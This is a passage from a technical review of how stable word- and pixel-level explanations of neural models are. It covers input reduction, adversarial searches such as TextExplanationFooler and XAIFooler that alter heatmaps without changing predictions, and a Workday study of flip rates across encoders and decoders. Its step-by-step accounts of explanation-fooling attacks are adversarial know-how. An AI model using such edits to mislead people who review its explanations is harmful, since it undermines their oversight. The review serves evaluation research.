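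Feng and colleagues also tested whether the fragments were peculiar to one model. They used BiMPM to reduce SNLI hypotheses, then gave 50 from each class to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The fragments must contain cues that both networks learned. Some of these may be legitimate, as with "sleeping", and others may be quirks of SNLI, whose hypotheses are known to reveal the label so often that a model can learn the task without seeing the premise. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the quirks but mainly blame poor estimates of uncertainty. The transfer result doesn't show which explanation is right, since two networks trained on the same data could share either fault.

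### How much the design can establish

Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted images over many steps to change the explanation as much as possible. In the QuickBooks example, input reduction chose each word to remove only because its score was the lowest. This makes the finding stronger, because it shows that a heatmap can change drastically without an adversary. The prediction also stays the same throughout, so every heatmap in the series explains the same answer.

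Deleting the lowest-scoring word tends to remove one of two words that can substitute for each other, so deleting a random word might change the heatmap less often.

The larger weakness is that the paper demonstrates the shift with an example but doesn't report how often it happens. Reducing each question produces several heatmaps, and the validation sets contain thousands of questions, so even a rare effect would yield a striking example. The average reduced lengths and the human scores are based on many examples, but they mostly measure overconfidence. This experiment alone can't show whether the top word changes after one deletion in 5% of texts or in 50%.

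The later steps are also weak evidence about ordinary text. Users would not type "Where did practice Super?", and by that point even the lowest-scoring word can matter a great deal. Deleting "Where" cuts DrQA's confidence in the start of the answer from 0.93 to 0.40. If the heatmap shifts after such a deletion, it does so because the model's output changed, which is ordinary first-order sensitivity. The QuickBooks shift is better evidence because it comes early. The question is still grammatical before "QuickBooks" is deleted, and afterwards only its end is missing. But the paper does not report confidences for those heatmaps, so readers cannot check how small the change in output was.

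Even the first heatmap depends on unnatural text, because leave-one-out scores each word by running the model without it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this makes the explanation depend on accidents of training. Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If an explanation replaces the word with a mask symbol, every score depends on the model's output for the mask, which never appeared in training. The random starting weights and the developers' choice of settings largely determine that output. In the same way, part of a heatmap's shift could come from the model's arbitrary behaviour on broken sentences rather than from what it learned about the words.

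This problem seems to be more serious for some models than others. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, erased highly ranked words from film-review sentences and checked whether Gemma-2b, a small decoder, assigned the result a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a version fine-tuned on the task, under 3% of the erased texts were that improbable. For a general instruction-tuned version, the share ranged from 20% to 81%, depending on the method that ranked the words. Input reduction erases the lowest-ranked words instead, so the percentages would differ. Still, the comparison suggests more caution with general-purpose models prompted to do a task than with classifiers trained for it.

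### Later tests on transformers and large language models

Input reduction shortens questions just as drastically with transformers. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, applied it to two pretrained transformers, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets. SQuAD questions fell from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet. On the other five datasets, the averages after reduction were between 1.1 and 2.6. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of the SQuAD cases. The most common reduced SQuAD question, at 40%, was an empty string, which means the model gave the same answer with no question at all. In those cases, a heatmap over the original question ranks words that the model did not need for its answer.

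People again did badly on the reduced questions. On 100 SQuAD examples, their F1 score fell from 91.2 on full questions to 41.6 on BERT's reduced questions and 37.6 on XLNet's, compared with 26.5 on randomly shortened ones. Longpre and colleagues conclude that these questions are no easier to understand than DrQA's, but they mislabel the 2018 experiment's F1 score of 31.7 as exact match. On F1, people did somewhat better with BERT's and XLNet's reduced questions than with DrQA's, although the people in the newer experiment also did better on full questions.

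Longpre and colleagues also tested the overconfidence explanation. Other researchers had found that pretrained transformers were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, even on text unlike their training data. If poor calibration caused the fragments, transformers should have left longer and more sensible ones, but they did not. The fragments also did not look like quirks of one dataset. A model trained on one dataset could often answer reduced questions made with a model trained on another. On average, these reduced questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain some useful signals that people cannot read.

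This is good evidence that dataset quirks are not the full explanation. It is weaker evidence against overconfidence in the sense Feng and colleagues meant. A model can be well calibrated on real questions, including unfamiliar ones, and still be far too confident about "news" or an empty string, as the 85% figure suggests BERT is.

Their comparison of retrained models addresses the concern about accidents of training. Fragments from copies of a model trained with different random seeds had an average Jaccard similarity of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. The surviving words therefore depend largely on what the model learned, though chance also plays a sizeable part. Input reduction rescores the words after every deletion, but Longpre and colleagues analyse only the words that survived, not how the rankings changed along the way. They replicated the evidence for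 overconfidence on transformers but did not test second-order sensitivity.

Other studies of classifiers mostly find that models tolerate heavy deletion. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) scored the tokens in each text once and removed the lowest-scoring half together. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept its prediction for 69% to 83% of the texts, depending on the dataset, while people judged 86% of a sample of such texts incomprehensible. A BERT essay grader in *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) stayed within 95% of its original performance after losing a quarter of the words. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) found that a recurrent network could still solve half of the problems it had originally solved after about two-thirds of their words were removed. It solved one with 99% confidence when only "his number0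 each his number1 many" remained.

*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) is an exception, because most of the reduced texts it discusses remained meaningful. It used input reduction to examine errors by BERT models that classify the sentiment towards a particular target in a review. Those texts were selected examples, but sentiment often depends on one or two words, so the few words left can be a fair summary of the evidence.

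Decoders can also lose many input words and still generate the same text, which is a stricter test than keeping one label. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took passages averaging 39 tokens and removed tokens one at a time for as long as Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, generated exactly the same continuation. On average, they could remove 61% of the tokens. The remaining text was often telegraphic and sometimes looked like an unstructured list, though the last token nearly always survived. They chose at random among the deletions that preserved the continuation and did not score importance, so the experiment produced no heatmaps to compare.

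With larger models, what remains can be quite orderly. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a worked example in a prompt that asks for programming requests to be turned into logical formulas. Their method tries deleting large chunks, then smaller ones, and keeps a deletion only if the model still produces the same formulas for two test cases. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it deleted 65% of the characters on average, and as much as 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. It tended to remove ordinary prose and keep the labels and formulas. Those are sensible parts to keep for this task, but the result comes from a single 1,749-character example whose format the model had to copy.

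In the experiments on Pythia and on the worked example, the researchers kept a deletion only if the output stayed the same. Current models do much worse when words are deleted without that check and without regard to importance. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words from questions by part of speech and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest filter removed function words such as "the" and "of", and the harshest kept at most 15 nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, reaching single digits in the worst cases. Even the mildest filter lengthened responses by an average of 18 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's answer may therefore survive one carefully chosen series of deletions but change under most others, so a very short remaining input is weak evidence that the deleted words were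 unimportant.

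## Searching for small edits that change the explanation

Unlike input reduction, an adversarial search keeps the text readable, or the image looking the same, and looks for the small edit that moves the explanation furthest. If $E(x)$ is the explanation of an input $x$, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x} D\big(E(x), E(x')\big) \quad \text{with the same predicted label for } x \text{ and } x'$$

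where $D$ is a distance between explanations.

### Images

Ghorbani and colleagues first asked this question about images. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, classified correctly, and let each pixel value change by no more than a fixed amount. People can't see the difference when the limit is 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. They explained each prediction with three methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer and compares it with a reference image.

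The search takes 300 small steps. At each step it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase $D$, and moves every pixel slightly in that direction. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original label. One variant tries to lower the importance of the top pixels, another to move the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third to move the highlighting into a chosen region. In one example of the third, the network still labels a photograph "trailer truck", but the highlighting has moved to a cloud above the truck.

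As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by the full amount allowed. At a limit of 8, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. The searched edits lowered both this overlap and the rank correlation much more. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three explanations to change.

The 30% figure makes random noise seem more destructive than it was. A standard ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated heatmaps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. Importance can also move from one pixel to its neighbour without any visible change. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise disturbed small patches of the heatmaps but did not substantially change their overall shape. Small shifts matter more in text, because moving the highlight from one word to the next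 can change what a reader concludes.

Later summaries sometimes overstate these results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues found edits that can change a gradient explanation by an "arbitrarily large" amount. This is impossible for a fixed ReLU network, which has a finite number of flat pieces and therefore a finite number of gradients. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide each heatmap by its total, so the differences between two heatmaps add up to at most 2.

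### TextExplanationFooler

An attacker can't change every word in a text slightly, so attacks on text replace a few words. Ivankay and colleagues designed TextExplanationFooler to do this using only a model's outputs and its explanations. It measures how much the explanation changes as $D = (1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the word scores before and after the edit. Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores rise and fall in proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. It uses the scores themselves, not their ranks, so a few large scores can dominate it. In the invented film review, changing "but" to "yet" gives a rank correlation of 0.14 but a Pearson correlation of 0.53, because "slow" keeps a much higher score than the other words.

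The attack has two stages:

1. *Rank the words.* It blanks out each word in turn by setting its embedding to zero, recomputes the explanation and records $D$. The words that change the explanation most go first. Leave-one-out importance instead measures the change in the *prediction*, so a word with a score of zero but strong interactions could come last by leave-one-out and first here.
2. *Choose replacements.* Working down the list, it skips common function words and looks up 15 candidate synonyms for each remaining word. It drops candidates with a different part of speech and tries the others in the text. Among those that preserve the label, it keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest, provided that this beats the best result so far. It stops once it has replaced a set share of the words, which was at most 40% in the experiments.

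The attack never inserts or deletes words, which avoids the alignment problems that deletions cause.

Ivankay and colleagues tested it on five datasets covering news topics (AG News), film reviews (MR and IMDB), Yelp ratings and fake news. On each, they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention layer, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They attacked gradient explanations, integrated gradients and attention weights, which show how heavily a model weights each position when it combines information. Their random baseline has the same rules on function words and parts of speech, but replaces words in random order with randomly chosen synonyms.

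The searched edits lowered the correlation more than the random ones for every dataset, model and explanation method. Ivankay and colleagues plot the averages without tabulating them, so their clearest numbers come from two examples, both for integrated gradients. In a 39-word news item about Romania offering the US military a base, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton", "location" to "places" and "romania" to "rumania". The model's confidence in the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the edits was −0.07. In a short review of a horror film, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

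The Romanian example fits the pattern of low first-order and high second-order sensitivity very well, and is presumably one of the more striking cases they found.

For gradients and integrated gradients, no architecture was clearly more robust than the others. Attention weights changed less in the transformers than in the LSTM. Within BERT, which has 144 separate sets of attention weights, those in the later layers tended to change more.

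Ivankay and colleagues also tested how much each stage of the attack contributes. The attack was only slightly weaker than the full version when it replaced words in random order but still chose the best synonym for each. When it kept the chosen order but picked synonyms at random, it was only slightly stronger than the random baseline. Most of its strength therefore comes from trying many replacements and keeping the most damaging one.

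Edits made for one model or explanation method also worked on others. They lowered the correlation more than random edits did, in some cases by about 0.4 when roughly a tenth of the words had changed, but much less than edits made for the target itself. Ivankay and colleagues then ran TextExplanationFooler on half of each test set and listed the most common replacement for each word. Applying this list to the other half, without querying any model, still lowered the correlation more than random edits did.

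An attacker could therefore prepare edits in advance, without access to the target system. But the edits may transfer simply because the replacement words are odd enough to disturb any model's explanation. The listed edits change "said" to "avowed", "new" to "nouvelle" and "movie" to "cinematographic".

### Taking account of how noticeable the edit is

Two edits can change an explanation equally even though one reads naturally and the other is gibberish. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

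$$k(x) = \max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{D\big(E(x), E(x')\big)}{d(x, x')}$$

A high $k$ means that a barely noticeable edit changed the explanation a lot. One version of the text distance $d$ uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Another is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

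Their attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, ranks words as TextExplanationFooler does but finds replacements differently. It blanks out a word and has DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, suggest 15 words that fit the context. TextExplanationFooler looks up synonyms without considering context, so it turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key". The new explanation's correlation with the original was 0.6, which makes $D$ 0.2, and $k$ was 1.1. When TransformerExplanationAttack changed "press" to "hit" in the same phrase, the correlation was −0.05, which makes $D$ 0.525, and $k$ was 30.

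In another example, a news item about Intel, the two attacks changed the explanation almost equally, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. As intended, $k$ still distinguished them, with a value of 20 for the newer attack and 4 for the older one, whose text included "insert a dies that summing support".

They compared the attacks across all edit sizes, for 16 combinations of model and explanation method on each dataset. For most combinations, the newer attack raised the overall value of $k$ by 30% to 50% when text distance was measured with a sentence encoder, and by 50% to 150% when it was measured with perplexity. The newer attack also lowered the correlations further, so the gain did not come only from smoother text.

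Because $k$ is a ratio, it is hard to interpret alone. When the text distance is nearly zero, a small error in the encoder's estimate can double $k$. An explanation that hardly moved after an almost invisible edit can get the same $k$ as one that reversed after an obvious edit. Although the definition maximises the ratio, the printed algorithm compares candidates only by how far they move the explanation. The improvement in $k$ therefore comes from better candidate words, and a search that also accounted for how much each edit changes the text might find higher values still.

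### How much the search adds

Explanations also change under random edits, and some change with no edit, so the size of a change found by searching for edits is hard to interpret without a comparison. Three studies of text provide such a comparison.

Sinha and colleagues rank words by leave-one-out importance. They go through the words from most to least important and try up to 50 nearby words as replacements for each. From the edits that keep the label, they select the one that changes the explanation most. Their baseline selects one of these edits at random.

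Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, replaced one, two or three words in 500 correctly classified texts from each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. They compared five explanation methods, including leave-one-out, on BERT and an LSTM. They took the replacements from a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. For comparison, they chose the word to replace at random but still searched for the most damaging replacement.

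Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, attacked LIME on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They first measured how much LIME's explanations vary on unedited text because of its random sampling. Their attack, XAIFooler, may replace up to a tenth of the words (or three words in short texts), but not the top-ranked words.

| Study | Explanation and model | Measure | Comparison | Searched edits |
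|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Integrated gradients, DistilBERT, up to 10% of words changed | Rank correlation | 0.80 (random edit) | 0.65 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa, up to 10% of words changed | Rank correlation | 0.81 (random edit) | 0.64 |
| Yang and colleagues | Leave-one-out, BERT, one word changed | Rank correlation | 0.76 (random word) | 0.64 |
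| Yang and colleagues | Gradient importance, BERT, one word changed | Rank correlation | 0.62 (random word) | 0.48 |
| Yang and colleagues | LIME, BERT, one word changed | Rank correlation | 0.84 (random word) | 0.80 |
| Burger and colleagues (2023) | LIME, BERT, long reviews | Top-5 overlap | 0.83 (no edit) | 0.72 |

The rows from Sinha and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues are for SST-2, which consists of short sentences from film reviews.

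The search makes a difference in every row, but the comparison value is already well below 1. In the results from Sinha and colleagues, random edits account for more than half of the drop in rank correlation. The gap is even smaller for their top-half overlap on DistilBERT, which is 0.77 after searched edits and 0.81 after random ones. Chance would give 0.5.

The leave-one-out row is closest to the question Feng and colleagues raised, because it uses the same score. After the most damaging single replacement, an average of 3.14 of the five most important words stayed in the top five. For two unrelated rankings of a 20-word sentence, the average would be 1.25. So a search that can change only one word usually leaves much of a leave-one-out explanation in place. The rank correlation for leave-one-out was higher in longer IMDB reviews (0.84 instead of 0.64), as one might expect when one word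 is a much smaller part of the text.

Yang and colleagues conclude that methods which delete words, such as LIME and leave-one-out, are more stable than gradient methods. Their ranking only partly supports this, because integrated gradients, a gradient method, came second, behind LIME but ahead of leave-one-out. A smoothed version of gradient importance came next, followed by gradient importance itself. Integrated gradients therefore held up well in this text study, as they did on images.

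With LIME, much of the change comes from the method's own randomness. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset in the 2023 study, an average of 85% of the top words stayed on top with no edit and 73% after XAIFooler's edits, so more than half of the turnover would have happened without the edits. Randomness could account for even more of it if LIME draws new random samples for each candidate edit, because the search will then tend to favour candidates whose samples happened to shift the explanation. A plain rerun does not capture this effect.

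Burger and colleagues criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples per LIME explanation instead of the default 5,000, which they say makes LIME look much less stable than it is. They also object to letting an attack replace top-ranked words, since a word removed from the text cannot stay in the explanation. XAIFooler's restriction prevents this. In one of their examples, a patient describes a rash and joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh without changing the predicted illness.

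The hate-speech example is less convincing. XAIFooler changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" then rose from fifth to first in importance. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so after the edit it scored both occurrences together. The new ranking can mislead a human moderator, but the change partly reflects how LIME counts words.

### Whether the edits preserve the meaning

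An explanation *should* change if an edit changes what the text says, even when the label stays the same. These studies therefore depend on replacements that keep the meaning, but many of the examples printed in the papers change it.

"Clinton" is not a synonym for "Rumsfeld". Donald Rumsfeld was the US defence secretary and the natural person for Romania to approach about a military base. The two names are probably close together in the embeddings because they appear in similar news stories. A different score for that one name would be reasonable, but it is harder to justify scores across the whole text becoming uncorrelated with the original ones. Still, the example would be stronger without the change of politician. The precomputed lists contain similar errors, such as replacing "oil" with "tar" and "bad" with "wicked".

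TransformerExplanationAttack has a related weakness, because the words it substitutes can fit the context but change the meaning. It changed the headline "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". Ben Roethlisberger was the Steelers' quarterback, so the new headline sets him against his own team. The sentence encoder still gave the two texts a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1.

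Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, point out an attack that passed all their automatic checks but changed "knees" to "hips" in a patient's description of a scaly rash on the "back, elbows, and knees". The location of a rash is evidence for a model that diagnoses illnesses from symptoms, so a good explanation might well change with it. A second search on the same text instead changed "covered" to "encompassed", which keeps the meaning but still brought the similarity of the LIME explanations below 50%. In another patient's text, changing "really" to "truly" was enough.

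Yang and colleagues asked four postgraduate students to rate how similar the edited texts were in meaning to the originals, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Average ratings were between 2.72 and 2.82 after one replacement and between 2.12 and 2.41 after three. Their claim that the meaning was unchanged is therefore reasonable for one replacement but overstated for three. They also repeated the attack on the LSTM with synonyms from WordNet, a standard dictionary database. With one word replaced, the rank correlation for leave-one-out rose from 0.86 to 0.89, so the stricter synonyms weakened the attack slightly but did not stop it.

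Some measures also count a harmless synonym as a changed explanation. Burger and colleagues rescored the attacks on short texts from their 2025 study, giving partial credit for synonyms. The success rate fell from 88% to zero by Jaccard similarity, and from 83% to 2% by Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved.

But the success rate stayed at 40% for the version of rank-biased overlap that gives most weight to the top of the list. The partial credit may also be too high, because it comes from word embeddings in which even "good" and "frog" are somewhat similar. The results suggest that many reported successes reflected little more than the attacker's own substitutions, while a sizeable minority changed which words ranked highest.

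Requiring the same label is also a weaker condition than requiring the same output. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, three replacements turn the review "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative throughout, but the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. In the Intel example, confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95. So part of the change in these explanations could be ordinary first-order sensitivity. The results for RoBERTa are cleaner evidence, because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 after as many as four replacements while its explanations changed about as much as DistilBERT's.

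### What a successful search can establish

A successful search proves that a damaging edit exists for that text and model, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, because these methods try only a small fraction of the possible edits. They usually choose one replacement before moving to the next word, and so miss replacements that work only in combination.

Burger and Walter replaced the usual word-by-word search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten edited versions of a text, recombines the best and changes them again, for up to ten rounds. They aimed to push the similarity of two LIME explanations below 30%, using the measure that gives most weight to the top words. On descriptions of symptoms, the word-by-word search succeeded for 9% of texts and the genetic algorithm for 45%. They used only about twenty texts, so the percentages are rough. Still, an explanation method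 may look robust only because the search was too weak to find the edits that change its explanations.

Thorough searches take a lot of computation, especially for large models. For a 100-word text, TextExplanationFooler needs 100 explanations to rank the words and up to 150 more to test 15 candidates for each of ten replacements. Leave-one-out makes about 100 model calls per explanation, so 250 explanations require about 25,000 calls. With LIME at its default setting, the total is 1.25 million. Burger and colleagues dropped the IMDB reviews from their 2025 study because they estimated that the attacks would take 125 days on a graphics card, even with DistilBERT.

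The experiments on text therefore used small models by current standards. The versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet that Ivankay and colleagues tested have between 109 and 125 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion. More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) attacks CLIP's heatmaps. With only partial knowledge of the model, the attack steers the highlighting towards a chosen target while the prediction stays the same, and it works across several architectures and explanation methods. So the weakness persists in models newer than the small image networks of 2017. But these edits are imperceptible changes to pixels, which makes them weak evidence of how far a change of wording can move the explanation of a large language model.

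None of these searches measures how often users would encounter such an edit. A 100-word text with 15 candidates for each word has 1,500 possible single-word replacements, and a search reports the most damaging one it finds, whether it is the only harmful edit or one of a thousand harmful edits. A single harmful edit is enough to matter if the concern is that applicants will tailor their wording to mislead a reviewer. The random baselines are more informative about whether a customer's choice between "movie" and "film" will change the highlighted word, although their replacements still come from a program rather than from people.

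## How often ordinary edits change the top word

Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday made random edits to texts and counted how often the top word changed. It changed after nearly half of the edits with encoders and about one in eight with decoders. These averages combine very different kinds of edit, and several details of the method may have exaggerated the difference between encoders and decoders.

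### The Workday experiment

They took 200 texts from each of three datasets, SST-2, AG News and IMDB, and edited every text in six ways:

- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet
- deleting words
- reordering words within a short stretch of text
- back-translation, which translates the text into German and then back into English

Each kind of edit had three settings. For the first five kinds, these affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words, chosen at random. Back-translation rewrites the whole text, and the paper does not explain how its three settings differ. With 18 edited versions of each text and six models, there were 64,800 checks of whether the word with the highest leave-one-out importance had changed.

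| Model | Parameters | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, AG News | Flip rate, IMDB | Average flip rate | Average if label unchanged | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
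| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The flip rate averaged 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, which is 73% lower. Changed predictions explain little of this, because the rates hardly change when only edits that preserve the prediction are counted. When a decoder's label did change, the published figures imply that its top word also changed in roughly 55% to 70% of cases.

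The top-5 overlap shows the same gap. A Jaccard similarity of 0.61 means keeping about 3.8 of the top five words, compared with 4.6 or 4.7 for similarities of 0.85 to 0.89.

The paper's 95% confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The interval for BERT on IMDB, 0.574 to 0.607, is about as wide as one would expect from 3,600 independent cases, but these cases are 18 versions of each of 200 texts. The gap between encoders and decoders is far too large for wider intervals to matter. Smaller differences, such as the one between Qwen 7B (0.147) and Qwen 14B (0.119), are less certain.

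Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 BERT cases from SST-2. Its flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same cases, and its top-5 overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.549. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder, not the choice of explanation method. However, they report no reruns on unedited texts, so LIME's random sampling may explain part of its higher flip rate. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's scores on tabular data varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeat runs.

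They did not try LIME on a decoder either, so nobody knows whether the decoders' advantage would hold with another method. The way a method removes words may also matter. Leave-one-out in the Workday experiment always deleted them, but *ICE* (2026), a study of seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, found that how faithful an explanation appears depends on how the test removes words.

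### Which edits change the top word

| Edit | Encoder flip rate | Decoder flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Reordering words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Swapping or deleting characters | about 0.6 | about 0.15 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

For the character edits, Zhang and colleagues report only that the decoders' flip rates were 72% to 74% lower than the encoders', not the rates themselves. The figures in that row are rough estimates from the overall averages.

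Each kind of edit gave the encoders a flip rate either above one half or close to zero, so their average of 0.47 depends mostly on how many high-rate and low-rate kinds the experiment included. On these figures, replacing a few words with synonyms would change BERT's top word about 3% of the time, and dropping several words would usually change it.

Most of the edits are also heavier than everyday mistakes. The mildest character setting makes one change per 20 characters, or 65 changes in a film review of 1,300 characters. The strongest makes about one change per word. No setting in the experiment therefore resembles correcting a single typo in a long document.

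Short texts have the opposite problem. The number of words to edit is rounded down, so a 5% edit leaves a sentence of 19 words or fewer unchanged. Many SST-2 sentences are that short, which lowers every model's flip rate on that dataset.

Edits rank in a similar order by how much they reduce newer models' accuracy. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points, while paraphrases did little harm and occasionally helped. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the open-weight models. Accuracy reflects first-order sensitivity, so this result cannot confirm the flip rates, but it makes the order of the rows more plausible.

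### Architecture or size

The smallest decoder in the experiment has 56 times as many parameters as the largest encoder. The decoders' lower flip rates could therefore come from their design, their size, or differences in training.

Size could account for the whole gap. Llama's flip rate fell from 0.150 at 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion. If the flip rate rises by a constant factor with every tenfold reduction in size, these two points imply a factor of about 1.9. A model with 118 million parameters, the average size of the two encoders, would then have a flip rate of 0.47, the same as the encoders' rate. Two points are a very weak basis for extrapolating across a 68-fold difference in size, and the close match is partly luck. Still, the experiment gives no reason to prefer architecture over size as the explanation.

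The evidence for a size effect within the decoders is limited. Zhang and colleagues report a 44% improvement, but they compare the average of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B with Llama 70B alone. The flip rate fell by 19% from Qwen 7B to Qwen 14B, and on SST-2 it hardly changed.

Predictions also become more stable as models grow. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models on texts with typos in 20% of the characters. The typos changed 16.0% of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% in one with 4 billion and 6.0% in one with 9 billion. In the smallest model, they changed 28% of decisions on a set of deliberately tricky inference problems, but no more than 3% on descriptions of patients, which contain several clues to the same answer.

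In the conference abstract, Zhang and colleagues state without qualification that decoders produce more stable explanations. In their 16 July 2026 revision, they limit the claim to "the model sizes we evaluate" and acknowledge that a clean comparison would need smaller decoders or larger encoders. Such models exist, so this is one of the easier gaps to fill.

### Matching words before and after an edit

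The flip-rate formula compares positions, so unless the program realigned the words, deletions could inflate the rate a great deal. Suppose an explanation is perfectly stable, always ranking the same word first, and an edit deletes $m$ of the $n$ words at random. If the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the chance that the edit deletes it or changes its position is

$$1 - \frac{n-m}{n(m+1)}$$

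This rate is 0.525 for a 20-word text that loses one word. Averaged over the three settings, it is 0.69 for texts of 20 words, 0.80 for 40 and 0.96 for 230, roughly the average lengths in the three datasets. The overall average is 0.82, close to the encoders' measured rate of 0.834. If the program really compared positions, a flip rate this high would not be evidence of instability.

The same arithmetic applies to the decoders, though, and their rate was only 0.198. Comparing positions could produce a rate that low only if the decoders' top word was usually at or near the start of the text. The decoders' result is easier to understand if the program matched words instead. A flip would then be unavoidable only when the edit deleted the top word itself, which happens in about 12% of cases, and the encoders' 0.834 would reflect real instability.

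The flip rate under reordering is also hard to explain by position alone. According to the paper, that edit moves at most 20% of the words, so a perfectly stable explanation would flip in about 12% of cases on average, far below the encoders' 69.2%. The character edits are stronger evidence because they leave each word in place unless they hit a space. The encoders' top word changed in roughly 60% of those cases, though the texts may have been badly garbled.

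So a matching error could have inflated the deletion figures without explaining the whole gap. The July 2026 revision doesn't settle whether this happened, but publishing the code or the flip rates with matched words would.

### Ties and labels that never change

When several words tie for the highest score, the program picks the leftmost. This rule is harmless if ties are rare, but they may be common when the decoder is very confident. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 1.000 for the full text and for every version with one word missing. Every word then scores zero, so the program picks the first. It would pick the same word again after almost any edit, and the experiment would record a stable explanation even though no word stood out.

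The top-5 overlap does not avoid this problem, because the top five would be the first five words. Such ties would also explain how the decoders could have a low flip rate after deletions, if the program compared positions. If larger models are more confident, ties could produce part of the trend with model size.

Scores that are tiny but not exactly equal would have the opposite effect, because meaningless differences in the sixth decimal place would decide the ranking and the top word would change often. Which effect dominates depends on how precisely the software reports probabilities. Zhang and colleagues mention very high confidence as a possible problem, but their check keeps only the cases where the label stayed the same, which does not remove the most confident predictions. A more useful check would count flips only in texts where deleting the top word lowers the confidence by at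 least, say, 0.05. The paper reports neither this count nor the size of the scores.

Among the encoders, RoBERTa kept the same label in 100.0% of the 10,800 comparisons and BERT in 99.2%, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words or characters. The decoders, which have far more parameters, kept theirs in 96.1% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the encoders' combination of steady labels and shifting explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox".

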